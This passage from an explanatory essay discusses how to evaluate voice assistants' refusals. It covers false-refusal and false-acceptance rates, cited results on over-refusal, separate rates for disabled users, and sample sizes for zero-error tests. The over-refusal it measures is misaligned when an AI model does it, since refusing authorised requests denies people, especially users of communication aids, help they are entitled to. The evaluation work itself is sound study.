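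If 2 per cent of requests are unauthorised, an assistant that allows every request is right 98 per cent of the time. Test results should therefore give false acceptances as a share of unauthorised requests and false refusals as a share of authorised ones.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) shows how misleading a single refusal rate can be. The researchers retrained a model to refuse more considerately and tested it on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 similar but unsafe ones. The retrained model refused only 3.6 per cent of the safe prompts, fewer than the original model did. But it also refused only 17.0 per cent of the unsafe ones, compared with 59.0 per cent for the original.

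Testers of voice systems have tended to look for misuse. Consumer Reports tried to make unauthorised clones, and its method couldn't measure how many honest customers the same products turned away. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that testers tried to make the company's new voice models impersonate people, with the surrounding safeguards switched off. Early rounds found the models already "policy-compliant by default" on voice cloning and impersonation. This is reassuring about fraud, but a model that never copied anyone's voice would also comply, and it would be no use to a patient like Alexis Bogan.

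The scoring should give credit for a useful alternative. *UpSafe°C* (2025) separates full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. On one set of harmless prompts, two retrained versions of a model fell short of full compliance 40 and 41 per cent of the time, but one gave a partial answer to 9.7 per cent of the prompts and the other to only 1 per cent. A partial answer isn't necessarily helpful, so for voice requests someone should judge whether the alternative would have met the person's need. An offer to write a toast for the widow to read might meet it, but a link to a help page wouldn't.

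An evaluation should report the false refusal rate for disabled users separately. Of 1,000 authorised requests, 100 might come from people who use communication aids. If the assistant refuses 30 of these and 18 of the other 900, its overall rate is 4.8 per cent, but the rate is 30 per cent for the people whom refusals harm most. The testers should include people who use eye gaze or switches, people with slurred speech, and people who act through a delegate, because the check may fail each group at a different step.

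### How many trials are enough

A small test can't rule out a low error rate, even if the assistant makes no mistakes. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that if nothing has gone wrong in *n* operations, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit for the true rate is about 3/*n*. An assistant that accepts none of 100 unauthorised requests could therefore still have a false acceptance rate of about 3 per cent. To bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent, it would need 3,000 trials without an error.

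The shortcut comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the highest error rate that would still produce no errors in *n* trials one time in twenty. It works for more than about 30 trials. With only ten, the full equation gives 26 per cent, so a test that includes ten AAC users and refuses none of them shows very little about AAC users.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A hundred sentences from one eye-gaze user mostly test how the assistant handles her. Fraudsters change their methods, so a hundred failed attacks with last year's cloning software cannot be used to estimate a maximum success rate for attacks with this year's. Testers should repeat the attacks with current tools. Whenever the developer tightens the check, they should also repeat the authorised requests.
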